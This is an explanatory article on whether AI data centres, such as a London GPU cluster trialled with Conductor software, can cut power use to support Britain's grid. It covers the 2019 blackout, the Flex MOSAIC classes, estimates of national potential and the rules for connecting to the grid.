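| Time | Seconds after the strike | What happened | Hypothetical cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | 0 | Lightning strikes the line | Order sent |
| 16:52:34 | 1 | Hornsea loses 737 MW, Little Barford loses 244 MW and small generators lose about 500 MW | 1% |
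| 16:52:58 | 25 | Automatic response stops the fall at 49.1 Hz | 19% |
| 16:53:13 | 40 | Frequency is slowly recovering | 30%, complete |
| 16:53:31 | 58 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips, losing 210 MW | 30% |
| 16:53:49 | 76 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and automatic disconnection begins | 30% |
| 16:53:58 | 85 | Little Barford's last turbine trips, losing 187 MW | 30% |
| 16:57:15 | 282 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | 30% |

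The white paper says that the two power stations lost 1.38 GW "within seconds". That total includes the two gas turbines at Little Barford, which tripped about a minute later. It omits the small generators on local networks, whose safety systems switched them off. TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* gives their loss as about 500 MW. The grid therefore lost nearly 1.5 GW in the first second and almost 1.9 GW in total.

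A 40-second cut would have been complete 15 seconds after the first fall in frequency ended, so it could have contributed only partly to stopping that fall. But it would have been in place 18 seconds before the next turbine tripped and 36 seconds before the automatic disconnection. The frequency would therefore have started its second fall from a higher level.

Replacing the 210 MW turbine's output with 30% power cuts would have taken 700 MW of computing, about 5,400 times the size of the London cluster. A 210 MW cut might have kept the frequency above 48.8 Hz and the customers connected. Only a simulation of the whole system could establish this, because the outcome also depended on how much response other providers had left at that point.

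Whether the cut finishes in time depends on how quickly somebody sends the order. The order had to go out within 18 seconds of the strike for the cut to be complete before the turbine tripped, and within 36 seconds for it to be complete before the disconnection. A control-room engineer who first had to work out what had failed could easily miss both deadlines. An automatic trigger at 49.7 Hz would remove most of this delay, but the trial tested orders that people submitted by hand.

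About 475 MW of fast batteries responded on the day of the blackout, according to Energy-Storage.news, but they did not prevent it. NESO's predecessor introduced Dynamic Containment the following year, so today's grid has more help in the first second after a fault. A GPU cluster would be most useful after fast batteries have stopped the fall in frequency, when slower resources have to take over before another fault occurs.

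### London in the Flex MOSAIC classes

EPRI used a scheme called Flex MOSAIC to design the tests. Rahkonen (2026) describes its five classes in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, written for the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators. The shortest notice in any class is five minutes, and the scheme does not measure responses in seconds.

| Class | Notice | Duration | Use per year | What London showed |
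|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, critical peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 1%, or 88 hours | Met at 10% depth |
| B, peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | Up to 5%, or 438 hours | Duration met at 10%, yearly use untested |
| C, prolonged | One day | Over 24 hours | Up to 10%, or 876 hours | Not shown |
| D, fast | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | Up to 8%, or 701 hours | Notice and duration met at 30–35%, yearly use untested |
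| E, fully grid responsive | 5 minutes | Over 24 hours | Over 30% | Not shown |

Class D fits the London results best, because the cluster made two cuts of 30% and 35% without notice and held them for at least two hours. But Class D also includes the requirements of Classes A and B, and a five-day trial cannot show that customers would put up with 701 hours of slowdowns a year, or nearly two hours a day.

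It is also unclear how deep a cut has to be, and Rahkonen reports that the scheme's developers are still discussing this. A demonstration tool on EPRI's website gives Class A to a data centre that can reduce its computing load by 20%. Only one London cut of more than five hours has a published depth, which was 10%. Emerald AI's Portland trial comes closer, with reported cuts of at least 25% for more than six hours. Its 24-hour event might count towards Class C or E if the cut was deep enough.

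An earlier draft of the scheme, EPRI's *Introducing, Integral*, would have been less favourable to the London trial. Its example table required every class, even the lowest, to help control frequency. EPRI described the table as illustrative, and the later classes don't include that requirement.

Grid operators do not have to accept these classes. EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* calls the framework "non-binding" and states that EPRI is not a standards-setting organisation. A British data centre can use its class label to begin discussing a grid connection, but it would still have to meet NESO's rules to sell a service and its network company's terms to connect.

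Like Mytton, Rahkonen thinks slowing jobs is an option mainly for companies such as Google that control their own computing. For large data centres, he expects the best option to be generators permitted to run for long hours.

### The claim of more than 2 GW

Particle.news' *UK Trial Shows AI Data Centers Can Cut Power Use 40%*, a news summary, reports that the partners believe their approach could return more than 2 GW to the grid at peak times. The estimate assumes that about 6 GW of British data centres would all cut their power by over a third, as in the trial. A 35% cut would return 2.1 GW, more than the 1.8 GW of upward Slow Reserve that NESO was planning to buy when that service began.

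This total applies the result from three racks of AI chips to every data centre in the country. The table shows how it shrinks under less generous, illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Total cut |
|---|---|
| All 6 GW cut by 35% | 2.1 GW |
| The sites draw only 80% of their 6 GW capacity | 1.7 GW |
| Half of that load is under software like Conductor | 0.84 GW |
| Cooling and losses take a steady sixth of the power | 0.70 GW |
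| The cut has to last ten hours, so its depth is 10% instead of 35% | 0.20 GW |

The share of load that software can control is probably the most important of these. Many data centres host websites, company databases and other services that cannot be delayed, and the trial did not test them. AI sites that mainly answer live requests may also have little work that software can slow.

Cooling is unlikely to make up the difference. Britain's demand peaks in winter, and Rahkonen points out that data centres typically use outside air for cooling in cold weather, so there is little mechanical cooling to turn down. In hot weather, the cooling systems run close to full capacity, and reducing them can make the computers slow down or stop within minutes.

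The sites would also have to respond together. A company could meet its own target by moving work to another British data centre, but in a national shortage this would not reduce total demand. If all the sites resumed work at once when the event ended, demand would rise by 2 GW. That is more than the 1.6 GW surge after England's match against Germany, so NESO would need to stagger the return.

How long the cluster must reduce its power depends on the type of shortage. A 35% cut for two to three hours covers much of a winter evening peak. Weak wind can last for days, and the longest published London test suggests the cluster could contribute much less during such a period.

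The word "return" may also mislead, because connecting 6 GW of new data centres and cutting their power by 2 GW at the peak still adds 4 GW to peak demand. Flexibility reduces the number of power stations and lines that new data centres need, but on these figures the grid would still have to supply most of their load.

### What models of the whole grid find

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the United States could connect 76 GW of new load without raising its peak demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, equivalent to 22 hours without any power. For the London cluster, that would be about 2,850 kWh a year, or 55 hours with power cut by 40%.

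The average cut is modest, but the cuts vary widely. The Duke researchers compared past demand with each region's record peak and treated the difference as room for new users. If existing demand reached the record again, there would be no room, and the new users would have to stop drawing power from the grid. In nearly nine out of ten hours that require a cut, they could keep at least half their power. A cluster that can cut its power by only 40% would still need a battery or generator for the worst hours.

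The estimate also leaves out the limits of individual power lines. A region may have spare capacity overall but none at the substation where a company wants to build. The researchers called their result a first estimate of how much load could fit, and a local network study could give a much lower figure. The same caution applies to Britain, where new data centres cluster around London.

Economists at MIT modelled three American regions in which data centres could move work from one hour to another. They found that this lowered the cost of the electricity system in every region because it flattened the peaks in demand. Its effect on emissions depended on the region. Where there was plenty of wind and solar power, data centres could use more of it. Elsewhere, moving demand away from the peak let coal and gas plants run more steadily, and emissions rose by up to 3%.

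This is relevant to the London carbon test, in which the cluster cut its power use when electricity was dirtier. A data centre that followed prices or peak demand instead would not necessarily lower emissions. The MIT result may matter less in Britain, which closed its last coal power station in 2024, but the model did not cover Britain.

Both studies assume that data centres will cut their power use as modelled. The London trial makes that assumption more plausible for cuts of up to 40% lasting a few hours, but it provides no evidence for complete shutdowns, which Duke's 76 GW figure depends on.

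### Can anyone guarantee the cut?

Joseph Bowring, who monitors the electricity market run by PJM, doubts that planners can rely on flexible data centres. In MIT Technology Review in June 2026, he objected that nothing guarantees a data centre will cut its power use when the grid needs it. If planners leave out a power station because of a promise that is later broken, other customers may lose their supply.

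The trial's perfect score does not show whether the response would meet the grid's needs, because the trial lasted only five days and had no paying customers. During a real shortage, a data centre might have urgent work and a good financial reason to ignore an order to cut power.

An operator paid for flexibility may still have a reason not to deliver it. A Quick Reserve provider that fails to deliver loses its availability payment for the affected period. NESO's auction accepts prices up to £999.99 per MW per hour. At Nebius's November prices, slowing on-demand work on a full cluster could cost nearly $7,000 per MWh. An operator whose customers pay those prices might choose to lose the availability payment instead.

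Contracts can include stronger penalties for data centres that fail to cut their power use, and good metering makes those penalties enforceable, but a fine after the event does not prevent a blackout. Power stations can also fail when the grid needs them. After the 2019 blackout, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) examined whether the companies involved had met their obligations, and the operators of Hornsea and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each. Planners hold spare capacity to cover unreliable power stations, and they could do the same for data centres once they had enough data on how often the cuts fail.

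A non-firm connection is the most convincing reply to Bowring, because the network company does not have to trust the software. It has the right to disconnect the whole site if Conductor fails to reduce the load. The software would mainly protect the data centre, by making a smaller cut in time to avoid disconnection. This arrangement works for an overloaded line, where there are usually minutes to act, but not in the first seconds after a power station fails.

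Some governments are making flexibility compulsory. Rahkonen reports that Texas already requires new users of 75 MW or more to take part in power reductions, and he expects other places with stressed grids to follow. Williams and colleagues note that a US federal order of December 2025 led some grid operators to revise their rules for non-firm service, which may let some data centres apply for such service.

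The partners accept that the response must be reliable to meet the grid's needs. In their white paper, they say that planners need flexible behaviour to be "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". The London trial provides some evidence that the cuts are repeatable. Enforcing them depends on the contract, and verifying them depends on a meter that the grid company trusts.

### What British connection rules allow

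Ofgem's current rules in principle allow network companies to offer non-firm connections, and British data centres can already choose one where it is offered. The first of the white paper's three proposed changes, "alternative connection agreements", would therefore mostly expand the use of an existing option.

A non-firm contract can require the customer to give up all its power, but a data centre with Conductor could offer only 30% or 40%. A contract with a guaranteed minimum supply would suit such a site much better. For example, a 100 MW site might have a firm right to 60 MW and accept cuts to the other 40 MW. The network company would still have to build enough capacity for the firm part.

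As of June 2026, Ofgem had left open the possibility of such arrangements but had not promised them. EPRI's open letter recommends that a site start with limited rights and gain firm service over time, which is similar to what the industry has asked Ofgem for.

The white paper's other two proposals are flexibility markets that are more attractive to large electricity users and network charges that vary with grid conditions. NESO's markets are already open to data centres that meet the rules on size, speed and metering. But selling Quick Reserve or Slow Reserve does not by itself move a data centre up the connection queue, because NESO buys those services for the national system, while a delayed connection often depends on a particular line or substation. To connect sooner, a developer needs its network company to include the promised cut in power use in the local plan and write it into the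 connection agreement.
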